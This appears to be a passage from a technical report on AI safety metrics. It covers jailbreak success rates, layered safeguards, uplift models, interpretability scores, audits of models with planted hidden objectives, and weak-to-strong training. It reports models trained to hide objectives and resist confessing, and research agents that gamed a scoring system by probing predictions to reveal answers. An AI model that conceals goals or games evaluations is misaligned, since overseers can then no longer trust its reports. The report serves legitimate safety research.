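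Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate after 1,000. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that the best attack on one try isn't always the best on many. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack started with a lower success rate than another but overtook it by the 15th try, so a developer that tested only single tries would have prepared for the attack that was weaker over many tries.

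The same average ASR can therefore correspond to very different risks. Suppose a test contains 100 requests and 1% of tries succeed. If every request succeeds 1% of the time, 63% of campaigns succeed at least once in 100 tries. If one request always succeeds and the other 99 never do, only 1% of campaigns succeed, provided each attacker is limited to one request chosen at random. But if all attackers can switch to the request that always succeeds and it serves their purpose, every campaign succeeds.

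In the running example, 0.0011% is stricter than necessary if requests differ in difficulty and attackers can't choose between them. It could be too lenient if attackers learn from their failures, because later tries would succeed more often than early ones. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that, even in simple tests, changing the order and number of tries reversed the ranking of two attacks, and a model that refused a request once sometimes answered it when the researchers repeated it unchanged.

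A developer could avoid the conversion by testing whole campaigns and comparing their success rate with 0.11%. The testers would need to be at least as persistent and adaptable as real attackers, and the developer would still have to allow for errors in judging which answers count as successes.

### Safeguards that fail together

Few developers would expect a single safeguard to stop 899 campaigns out of 900, so they use several. If two safeguards each let through one campaign in 30 and their failures are independent, both fail in one campaign in 900, which is exactly the limit in the example. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula for two safeguards that face the same input, whether or not their failures are independent. If both safeguards have the same failure rate $p$, it simplifies to:

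$$P(\text{both fail}) = p^2 + \rho\,p\,(1-p)$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the failures. It is zero if they are unrelated, and one if the two safeguards always fail together. Applied to whole campaigns, with both failure rates at one in 30, the formula gives these results:

| Correlation | Campaigns that get through | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11% | At the limit |
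| 0.01 | 0.14% | 1.3 times |
| 0.1 | 0.43% | 3.9 times |
| 0.5 | 1.7% | 15.5 times |

The product of two small failure rates is tiny, so even a weak correlation between the failures can raise the combined rate well above it. A developer that multiplies the rates without measuring the correlation could easily miss most of the risk.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small model with downloadable weights, using 100 harmful requests and three runs of each attack. One safeguard was a guard model, a separate AI model that checks prompts and answers. It provided nearly all the protection, so they also tested the other six without it. When they attacked those six one at a time, between 65% and 75% of attacks succeeded. Multiplying the six rates would give a success rate of about 14% against the combination. The researchers made a more careful prediction of 47% by counting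 the requests that had succeeded against every one of the six separately. When they attacked the six working together, 57% of attacks succeeded.

Alotaibi and Ahmed found that 71% of the association between the six safeguards arose because some requests were easier to get answered than others. Two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model tended to succeed on the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards had a clearly higher correlation, so they did not find that particular pairs shared blind spots. Choosing safeguards that work in different ways may therefore help less than developers hope, because all of them protect the same model, and the same requests tend to be easier to get answered.

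The guard model's failure rate also depended on the attack method. It let through 3% of attacks from one automated method and 19% from another, even though the second had about a thirtieth of the search budget. A developer that had tested only the first method would have underestimated the failure rate in its risk calculation by a factor of about six.

Extra layers also block more harmless requests from ordinary users. All seven safeguards together reduced successful attacks to about 2%, but they refused 83% of the harmless requests in one set and 398 of 400 in another. The study used two small, old models, single messages and two kinds of attack, so these percentages probably don't describe a current commercial system. The formula still applies to any system, and a developer that relies on layers needs to attack the complete combination to measure its performance.

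### Measuring the attacker's effort

An attack success rate depends on how many tries the tester allows. Clymer and colleagues avoid this problem in their example safety case by measuring how much time someone needs to evade the safeguards. They imagine an assistant that would be dangerous without safeguards, attacked by novices who have little relevant experience and less than $30,000. They count an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

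The developer first asks experts on the threat to write a representative set of harmful requests. A paid red team, meaning people who attack a system to test it, then tries to get the model to answer these requests. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. For each member of the team, this produces a curve showing how many requests they fulfilled after a given amount of time.

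Some safeguards, such as account bans, need separate treatment. If the developer banned its testers whenever they triggered an alarm, they would have less time to look for weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues would instead let them continue and add the time a real attacker would need to get a new account. A second team estimates this time by trying to evade the identity checks. The developer then combines the curves and extends them beyond the period of the test.

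An "uplift model" converts the result into risk. It uses two further curves. A time-cost curve, $p(t)$, gives the probability that an attempt succeeds if the attacker spends time $t$ on it. There is one for each situation: no assistant, an assistant without safeguards, and an assistant with them. The willingness-to-pay distribution, $f_T(t)$, describes how long attackers are prepared to spend. With $a$ attempts per year and damage $D$ per success, the equations are:

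$$U(A_{\text{post}}) = R(A_{\text{post}}) - R(A_{\text{none}}) \tag{1}$$

$$R(A_{\text{none}}) = aD\int_0^\infty p_{\text{none}}(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt \tag{2}$$

$$R(A_{\text{post}}) = aD\int_0^\infty p_{\text{post}}(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt \tag{3}$$

$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right) \tag{4}$$

The first equation defines uplift, $U$, as the yearly risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant. The next two calculate those risks by averaging the probability of success over the amounts of time different attackers are willing to spend. In the fourth equation, $Q$ is the number of requests an attacker makes per day without safeguards, and $E(r)$ is the total time needed to get $r$ requests past the safeguards. An attacker who would have finished $r$ requests after $r/Q$ days needs $E(r)$ more days to reach the same probability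 of success.

The published equation 2 uses $p_{\text{pre}}$, the curve for an assistant without safeguards. This must be a slip, because the equation is meant to give the risk with no assistant, so the version above corrects it. With the printed curve, equation 1 would compare the assistant with and without its safeguards, and uplift would be negative whenever the safeguards slowed attackers down.

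Delay reduces risk when fewer attackers are willing to do the longer work. Suppose, hypothetically, that an attack takes 100 days of work with the unrestricted assistant, that 20% of the 50 yearly attackers are willing to spend that long, and that one in ten of those who finish succeeds. The success rate is then 2%, as before, or one event per year. If evading the safeguards lengthens the work to 200 days and only 5% of attackers are willing to spend that long, the success rate falls to 0.5% and the risk to 0.25 events per year.

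That would still be far too much for the developer in the example. Without AI there would be 0.1 events per year, so the assistant adds 0.15, which is 150 times the limit. To add only 0.001, the safeguards would have to discourage all but 2.02% of attackers. This would take a delay of about 165 days if the share of willing attackers continued to fall by a factor of four for every extra 100 days of delay, and about 331 days if it only halved. The required delay depends heavily on how patient attackers are, which the developer can only estimate by asking experts.

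At a share of 2%, the assistant would be no more useful than working without AI. Further delay would not reduce the risk, because attackers could ignore the assistant. Equation 4 does not enforce this limit, so a developer using it should check that $p_{\text{post}}$ never falls below $p_{\text{none}}$. Otherwise the model would overstate the safeguards' effect by counting attacks as prevented that would have happened even without AI.

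An average delay can also be misleading. If one attacker in ten got past the safeguards in a day, that group alone would add about 0.09 events per year, 90 times the limit, even if everyone else gave up. Clymer and colleagues account for this by treating $E(r)$ as a random quantity with its own distribution. The developer therefore needs to know how quickly the fastest attackers succeed as well as how long a typical attacker takes.

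Money is another way to measure effort. The research organisation FAR.AI tested how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that jailbreaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 each, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaking. That would hardly discourage a novice with thousands of dollars to spend from attacking either of the first two models.

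### When one jailbreak works for everyone

The calculation so far assumes that one attacker's success doesn't help the next. That assumption can fail if someone publishes a universal jailbreak, which works across a wide range of harmful requests. All 50 attackers in the example could then get through in the same year, including those who would never have found a weakness themselves. Breadth is also one of the factors that make a jailbreak more serious on Anthropic's draft scale.

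The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says its testers found such a jailbreak in every system they examined. They also found that an expert needed 10 minutes to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than 7 hours to break those of a model released six months later. The institute expects a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack, but a novice who can copy the expert's jailbreak doesn't have to develop one. Seven hours is also very little compared with the 165 days in the invented example.

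An average ASR measured before release does little to predict the effect of a universal jailbreak, because it reflects how the safeguards perform before anyone has found and shared one. Suppose the safeguards in the example work perfectly except when a universal jailbreak is in circulation, and that attackers can immediately use the model's help to cause harm. Since the deployment can tolerate only 0.11% of campaigns getting past the safeguards, the jailbreak could be available for only 0.11% of the year, or slightly under ten hours.

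In reality, an attacker who needs months of help can't do much in ten hours, so the developer has time to react. Clymer and colleagues build their safety case around this delay. The developer tests the safeguards before release and keeps testing them afterwards, with a red team that also searches the internet and black markets for jailbreaks. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has one month to fix the safeguards or restrict access to the assistant.

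The researchers tested the one-month rule with a simulation. Novices start their attempts at random times, and at a chosen moment a universal jailbreak makes all the safeguards useless. Attackers who are already partway through keep their progress and continue at the speed of someone using an unprotected assistant. The researchers averaged the yearly risk at each point in time over many runs. With their example inputs, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, so a response within one month would be fast enough.

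The three-month figure comes from those inputs. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary. A developer would have to repeat the simulation with its own estimates. If novices could finish in a few days, a month would be far too long.

The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak does not change how many people attempt an attack or when they start. This seems optimistic for a widely publicized jailbreak. If it attracted ten times as many attackers, the risk would reach the limit sooner, and the developer might find out about the extra attempts only after they had begun.

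### Limits of the safety case

The uplift model relies on six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues write that some are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error would overstate the risk. For example, they let the red team choose the easiest requests first, whereas a real attacker would need answers in a particular order. They also want the testers to be more skilled than novices and to own no shares in the developer, since shareholders would benefit from a quick release.

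Other assumptions are harder to make conservative. In the uplift model, the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. A real assistant might also encourage someone to start or suggest a more damaging target, so the developer would have to raise its estimates of $a$ and $D$ to compensate. Clymer and colleagues list expert assessment as the only evidence for several important claims, including that the test requests represent what attackers would ask and that the estimates in the uplift model are conservative. A developer could therefore run an excellent red-team exercise and still misestimate the risk because its experts misjudged how attackers behave.

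Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters, though they think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. They also recognise that making every estimate pessimistic may cause a series of false alarms, which would burden developers and make people less likely to believe the next warning.

The approach works best when attackers have few ways to cause the harm and need a long time to prepare. In cybersecurity, there may be so many ways to cause damage that no set of test requests can represent them all. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing requests that are especially easy to get answered or similar to harmless ones. If testers can't get past the safeguards with those requests, attackers probably can't with the others. This is plausible, but the developer would need evidence that the requests it chose were among the easiest.

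They leave open what to do about harms that need only a few requests. An attacker who can do serious damage with one answer might finish before the developer notices the jailbreak, so neither the delay nor the one-month rule offers much protection. For such a harm, the developer would need to prevent the first success, which is the case the required ASR of 0.0011% describes.

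## What explained variance can and cannot show about safety

Researchers mainly use explained variance to measure how closely a sparse autoencoder (SAE) reproduces a model's internal activity. Unlike an attack success rate, it doesn't count events that could hurt anyone.

When a language model processes text, each layer of its network represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, the activations. Individual numbers often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation was that networks store more concepts than they have numbers by giving each concept its own direction, meaning a pattern across the whole list. An SAE tries to find these directions. Its encoder converts the list of activations $x$ into strengths for a much larger set of features, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then adds up the directions of the active features to rebuild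 the list:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{j} z_j\, d_j$$

Here $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$, $d_j$ is its direction, and $b$ is a constant. The set of directions is called a dictionary. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder until the rebuilt list $\hat{x}$ is close to $x$ with only a few features active. If this works, a researcher can read thousands of numbers as a short list of features, such as a feature for legal terminology.

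### Two scores for a reconstruction

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the usual formula for explained variance, where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many tokens:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\mathbb{E}[x]\rVert^2}$$

The other common score, loss recovered, measures whether the model still works with the copy. Researchers replace the activations with the SAE's reconstruction, let the model continue, and measure its loss, which is higher when it predicts the next token badly. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, define the score as:

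$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

$H_{\text{orig}}$ is the loss of the untouched model, $H^*$ the loss with the reconstruction, and $H_0$ the loss when researchers set the activations to zero.

| Score | Explained variance | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No better than always guessing the average activations | Predictions as bad as with the activations set to zero |
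| 90% | Squared error is a tenth of that from guessing the average | The reconstruction avoids nine tenths of the damage from zeroing |
| 100% | Exact copy | Predictions as good on average as the original model's |

A score of 90% on either measure still leaves substantial error. Explained variance uses squared errors, so at 90% the typical error is about a third as large as the activations' typical distance from their average. For loss recovered, suppose the original loss is 2 and zeroing the activations raises it to 12. At 90%, the loss is 3, so the probability the model typically gives to the correct next token has fallen from about 14% to 5%.

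In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. It recovered 98.2% of the loss, but GPT-4 with the reconstruction predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The score was high because it was measured against replacing the activations with zeros, which does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. Other researchers replace the activations with their average instead, so a pass mark of 90% would require different reconstruction quality in different papers.

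Even perfect explained variance wouldn't show that anyone understood the model. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could give every possible activation its own feature. It would then reproduce every activation exactly, but its features would have no useful structure.

### What a high score can leave out

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) provides the most extreme recent example. Many language models produce a few enormous activation values, which affect how the model distributes its attention between tokens. These values can put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well gets a high explained variance score almost regardless of how well it reconstructs the rest.

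The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on the open model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Judging from their figures, all other directions together held only about 0.11% of the total variance, so missing a third of it lowered the score by only about 0.04 percentage points. An SAE with one feature that copied the dominant direction perfectly would have scored about 99.89% without describing anything else in the model.

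Delisle and Tan also propose a correction, which removes the dominant direction before training the SAE and adds it back to the reconstruction afterwards. This reduced the error in the other directions by about a third for Qwen, but by only 0.8% to 4.9% for the other models they tested. Anyone who reports explained variance could at least report it without the dominant direction.

In a real model, nobody has a complete list of the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known ones. Under realistic conditions, where some features were much more common than others, four types of SAE each explained 71% of the variance. Three found only 7–9% of the features, and the best found 43%. Almost all the features they found were among the most common. A dangerous mechanism may be active only rarely, so an SAE could miss it while still explaining most of the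 variance.

The artificial features had independent random directions, so the exact percentages may not apply to real models. But the researchers also trained SAEs on real models while holding parts of each SAE at or near random values. These SAEs explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for normal ones, and scored 0.87 instead of 0.90 on a test of how easily a language model could interpret their features. Good scores therefore don't necessarily mean that an SAE has learned the model's own features.

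A small share of the variance in a model's representation can also influence its behaviour more than a large share. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues split a model's representation of a concept into two parts. One part consisted of directions closely linked to words the model might produce, and typically held 6–7% of the variance. When they swapped this part for the matching part of another concept, the new concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. When they swapped the remainder, which held over 90% of the variance, the new concept appeared in only 5%. The experiment did not test whether SAEs miss the influential part, and nobody appears to have replicated it.

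### Why no required value follows

Explained variance weights each direction by its size, which may not reflect how dangerous it is. Suppose a hidden mechanism for inserting flaws into code accounts for 0.1% of the variance in a model's activations, and an SAE explains 99%. The unexplained 1% is ten times the mechanism's share, so it could contain the whole mechanism. Even at 99.9%, the SAE could still miss all of it. Only a score above 99.9% would guarantee that the SAE had captured at least part of the mechanism.

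This doesn't give a required value, because the 0.1% is invented. To derive one, a developer would need to know the smallest share of variance that a dangerous mechanism could account for, and it can't measure the share of a mechanism it hasn't found.

Averaging over ordinary text makes the problem worse. If the mechanism were active on one token in a million and accounted for half the variance there, its share of the total would be:

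$$\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 0.5 = 0.00005\%$$

This assumes those tokens have as much variance as any others. An SAE could miss the mechanism entirely and still explain 99.99995% of the variance. If the mechanism responded only to a secret password, it might never be active during the test. Delisle and Tan took their activations from 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text, which is a reasonable sample of ordinary language but would probably not include an attacker's password.

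Current methods may also be unable to reach such scores without copying a dominant direction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports a curve fitted to SAEs of different sizes on one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B. As the dictionary grows, the unexplained share falls towards 18.6% instead of zero. The curve extends beyond the sizes tested, so it does not prove a permanent limit. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) divides the unexplained part into features missing from the dictionary and two kinds of error, one of which can be predicted from the activations with a linear formula. None of these categories separates dangerous from harmless content.

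### Better scores and practical tasks

SAEs with higher explained variance are not consistently better at practical tasks, which makes the score less useful as an indirect measure of safety. Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 SAEs of seven types on eight measures. The Matryoshka type, which learns general features as well as specific ones, was only average at reconstruction but did best on five of the eight measures. Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better, but in most types they were worse at keeping concepts apart.

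Some of those measures were unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that scores on two of them could fall as an SAE received more training, which would suggest that an untrained SAE was better. Two of Matryoshka's five wins were on these measures, so the case for it is weaker than it first appeared.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to use SAEs to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training data, but the SAEs underperformed. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also reports that adding SAEs to ordinary classifiers did not consistently improve them, even in difficult conditions where researchers had expected the features to help. These results don't rule out other uses, such as discovering concepts nobody thought to look for, but they undermine the use of reconstruction scores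 as evidence of practical value.

By late 2026, some researchers had returned to studying individual neurons. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread the early evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

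Explained variance doesn't apply to neurons, because they need no reconstruction, but a similar problem arises when researchers study only the most active ones. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) describes a test in which Cammarata's colleagues kept the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the active parts of each layer, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. For the same rise in loss, the smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons per token and the largest needed 21.5%, although that was about twenty times as many neurons. A 2.9% rise in average loss is weak evidence of what the discarded neurons do on rare inputs.

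### Replacing the score with a detection task

A developer can derive a threshold if it uses interpretability to detect something specific, such as requests for help with a serious attack. The developer can then calculate risk using the detector's recall (the share of dangerous requests it flags) and its false positive rate (the share of harmless requests it flags).

In an invented example, a service receives a billion requests a year, of which 1,000 are dangerous. Its detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%.

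| Invented figures | Dangerous requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 999,999,000 |
| Flagged | 900 | 9,999,990 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,999,010 |

The detector produces ten million flags, and only about one in 11,000 is correct, because harmless requests outnumber dangerous ones by a million to one and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Spending one minute on each flag would take about 83 full-time reviewers.

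To find the required recall, the developer also needs a limit on harm. Suppose that each dangerous request has a one-in-1,000 chance of leading to a harmful event unless somebody stops it, and that the limit is 0.01 events per year. Without a detector, there would be one event per year. The required recall is:

$$1 - \frac{0.01}{1{,}000 \times 0.001} = 99\%$$

The required false positive rate depends on how many flags the developer can review. A developer that can review 100,000 a year would need a rate of about 0.01%. The detector in the example misses ten times too many dangerous requests and raises about 100 times too many false alarms. Making it more sensitive would catch more dangerous requests but also raise more false alarms, so the developer has to meet both requirements at the same setting.

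A two-stage system would meet both requirements if each stage had a recall of 99.5% and a false positive rate of 1%, and their errors were independent. But the two detectors will often flag the same harmless requests, much as the layered safeguards in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study tended to fail on the same requests.

### How well current detectors work

The guard model in that study and the phishing detector that Jackson and colleagues cite both had recall below the example's 99%. The phishing detector raised no false alarms, but that can easily happen in a small test, so whether the result is good enough for a billion requests depends partly on how many harmless messages the test included.

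Chess is an unusually clear test of detectors that use a model's activations, because researchers know exactly what is on the board. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a study of a model trained on written chess moves. The best sparse autoencoders scored 0.85 out of 1 at working out the board's state, while linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled examples, scored 0.98.

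The researchers also found a flaw that could affect safety tests. At an early layer, where the model had little information about the board, SAEs still scored 0.52 because many pieces were on their starting squares. When the researchers excluded those squares, the score fell to 0.01. A detector of dangerous requests could likewise get a good score from obvious cases and miss the subtle ones.

Detectors based on single neurons need no extra training. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that they generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than trained classifiers. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model is cheating on a task to get a better score. The company presents them as efficient enough for real-time use at scale, where even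 a small false positive rate would produce many false alarms.

### Searching for a planted flaw

Detectors look for something the developer has already described. An alignment audit is a broader search for hidden or unintended behaviour in a model. To test how well audits work, researchers plant a flaw and see whether an auditor who doesn't know about it can find it.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an early experiment by Marks and colleagues. One team trained a model to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this objective. Several other teams investigated the model with conversations, interpretability tools and searches of its training data. Several found the hidden objective, but the team without access to the training data failed. An outside auditor would often lack that access too.

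In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran such experiments on a much larger scale. They trained each copy of the open model Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. They then trained each copy not to confess, using one of two methods, which gave 56 models. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each investigation ended with ten guesses and succeeded if at least one was right.

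| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat and a method for making the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and varied openings for the model's own replies | 51.6% |
| Chat and varied prompts that get the model to write as the user | 53.2% |
| Chat and varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The three best tools used another AI model to write varied openings, prompts and texts. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. Some other tools that used the models' activations helped on the easier models, but not on those trained more strongly against confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce useful evidence without improving the audit, because the agent ignored or misunderstood it.

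These success rates are a form of recall, and they can go into a calculation. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden flaw of this kind, and an audit has a 58% chance of finding it and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the probability of a flaw falls to:

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.42}{0.1 \times 0.42 + 0.9} \approx 4.5\%$$

A clean audit would therefore cut the probability roughly in half. Reducing it to 0.1% would require a recall of about 99.1%. The calculation depends on the 10% starting probability, which nobody knows how to estimate well, and real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones.

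Repeating the same audit may not close the gap. With chat alone, the agent found a behaviour related to animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17. With summaries from Petri, an automated tool that holds long probing conversations, it found the animal welfare behaviour in 37 runs and the deference in 41. Using both methods would therefore probably find more flaws than using either one twice.

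The experiment doesn't provide a false positive rate, because all 56 models had a planted behaviour. An agent that can make ten guesses might also report a problem in a normal model. Before relying on such an audit to block a release, a developer would need to test it on models with no planted behaviour.

### A research guide and a possible necessary condition

There is still a good case for using explained variance to guide research. Researchers developing SAEs need to compare many similar versions, and Chanin found that no other measure separated them as clearly as reconstruction error. When he compared four versions of one type of SAE, only seven of 34 measures showed differences he could confidently distinguish from chance, and four of those seven were reconstruction measures.

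Training for reconstruction can also produce useful tools. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild them from the description. The training rewarded only reconstruction, but the descriptions also became more informative. Agents with this tool did better than agents without it at auditing a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without access to the model's training data. This audit result is much better evidence of the tool's value for safety than its reconstruction score.

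A high explained variance score does not seem necessary for detection. Karvonen and colleagues, in evaluating SAEs, treat a good balance between accurate reconstruction and few active features as necessary but not sufficient. However, a linear probe can detect a concept from one direction and ignore the rest of the activations, so it could have excellent recall while explaining almost none of the variance. Delisle and Tan cite work by Saraswatula and Klindt, who rescaled activations so that large directions no longer dominated. This made SAEs worse at reconstruction but better at detecting concepts from a few features.

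Near-complete reconstruction matters more if a developer claims to have inspected all of a model's mechanisms and found none dangerous, because nobody has inspected the parts missing from the reconstruction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a study in which about 100 SAE features explained most of a small model's behaviour on a grammar task, but removing the unexplained remainder severely disrupted the model. A developer could remove the remainder from its own model and check whether a dangerous behaviour disappeared, but only for a behaviour it already knew how to trigger.

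## What gap recovered says about the errors that remain

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is more closely related to harm than explained variance is, because it is based on how often a model gets answers right. But PGR only compares one model's accuracy with that of two others. To judge whether a system is safe enough, a developer needs to know how many errors remain and what harm they could cause.

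The metric comes from research on weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker model or a person supervises a stronger model. Companies train chatbots partly on people's judgements of their answers, which works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. If a future model writes a million lines of complicated code, its supervisors may be unable to judge whether the code is safe to run. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this problem by using a small model in place of the human supervisor (*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, 2023).

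They first trained the small model on correct answers and measured its accuracy (weak). They then trained a large model on the small model's answers to new questions, mistakes included (achieved). Finally, they trained the large model on correct answers to see how well it could do (ceiling). The score is:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{achieved} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

A score of 0 means the student does only as well as its supervisor, a negative score means it does worse, and a score of 1 means weak supervision works as well as correct answers. Burns and colleagues hoped for high scores because a large model has often learned the relevant concepts before this training, so the supervisor only has to bring out what the student already knows.

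### How much of the gap researchers have closed

The 2023 experiments used models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task.

| Task | PGR with simple training | PGR with the best additions |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Nearly 0.8 for the largest gap between models, up from about 0.25 |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 for some small gaps | Higher when models of intermediate size passed the training on in steps |
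| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.4, but only by using correct answers to decide when to stop training |

Weak supervision worked worst on the preference task. That task matters most for safety, because developers train chatbots with reward models, which predict preferences.

Later methods closed nearly the whole gap on some tasks. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trained a small network to predict whether each of the weak model's answers was right, using that model's internal activations. The student was then trained only on the answers the network rated most likely to be right. On general knowledge questions, six of eight students matched or outperformed students trained on correct answers, according to a significance test.

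Uzunoğlu and colleagues measured recovery from the accuracy of the untrained student, not that of the weak supervisor. The choice makes a large difference. The table applies both formulas to one of their students, a 13-billion-parameter model whose supervisor was right 43.1% of the time.

| Training of the student | Accuracy | Recovery from untrained student | PGR from weak supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
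| None | 73.8% | 0 | 0.81 |
| Randomly chosen weak answers | 74.7% | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| Trusted weak answers | 80.9% | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Correct answers | 81.2% | 1 | 1 |

By the usual formula, this student had a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.81 before training. Ordinary weak supervision raised its accuracy by less than one percentage point, but someone who saw only the resulting PGR of 0.83 might think the training had worked well. Even the best weakly supervised version got 19% of the questions wrong. On competition mathematics, another student recovered about 91% of the possible improvement and still got nearly three quarters of the problems wrong.

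In 2026, AI agents took over some of this research. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a preference task and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

Because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, some trained models from many random starting points and kept the one that scored best. Others changed a single prediction and checked whether the PGR rose, which revealed the correct answer. Wen and colleagues had not foreseen any of these tricks, and concluded that researchers should test the agents' ideas on new datasets.

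The best method also worked on mathematics and code, while a second worked on mathematics but failed on code. Wen and colleagues also trained Claude Sonnet 4 with a method that had earlier scored 0.78, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect that they had not drawn out the larger model's own preferences well enough, so a better attempt might succeed. The 0.97 score so far comes from two small models on one kind of task.

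A follow-up study had more success with transfer. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents work on ten problems, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. For all ten, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score a method closed. This measure is easier to convert into an error rate than PGR, because a perfect score always means zero errors. If a model originally fails 40% of the time and a method closes 80% of the gap, the model still fails 8% of the time. The paper version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), cautions that the results may not carry over to research that is hard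 to supervise. The researchers also did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

### The PGR that a permitted error rate requires

Two systems with the same PGR can have very different error rates.

| Invented figures | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Weak accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Ceiling accuracy | 90% | 99.9% |
| PGR | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Achieved accuracy | 84% | 97.9% |
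| Remaining errors | 16% | 2.1% |
| Remaining errors compared with the ceiling | 1.6 times as many | 21 times as many |

System B makes far fewer errors but falls much further short of its ceiling. A developer that planned for the ceiling rate of one error in 1,000 would get about 21 in 1,000.

To find the PGR it needs, a developer can start from error rates. If the weak supervisor's error rate is $e_w$ and the ceiling error rate is $e_c$, the student's error rate is:

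$$e = e_w - \text{PGR} \times (e_w - e_c)$$

Setting $e$ equal to the permitted error rate, $\varepsilon$, and solving for PGR gives:

$$\text{required PGR} = 1 - \frac{\varepsilon - e_c}{e_w - e_c}$$

For System B, with a weak error rate of 10% and a ceiling error rate of 0.1%, the results are:

| Permitted error rate | Required PGR |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.51 |
| 1% | 0.91 |
| 0.2% | 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 1 |
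| 0.05% | Not achievable by closing the gap |

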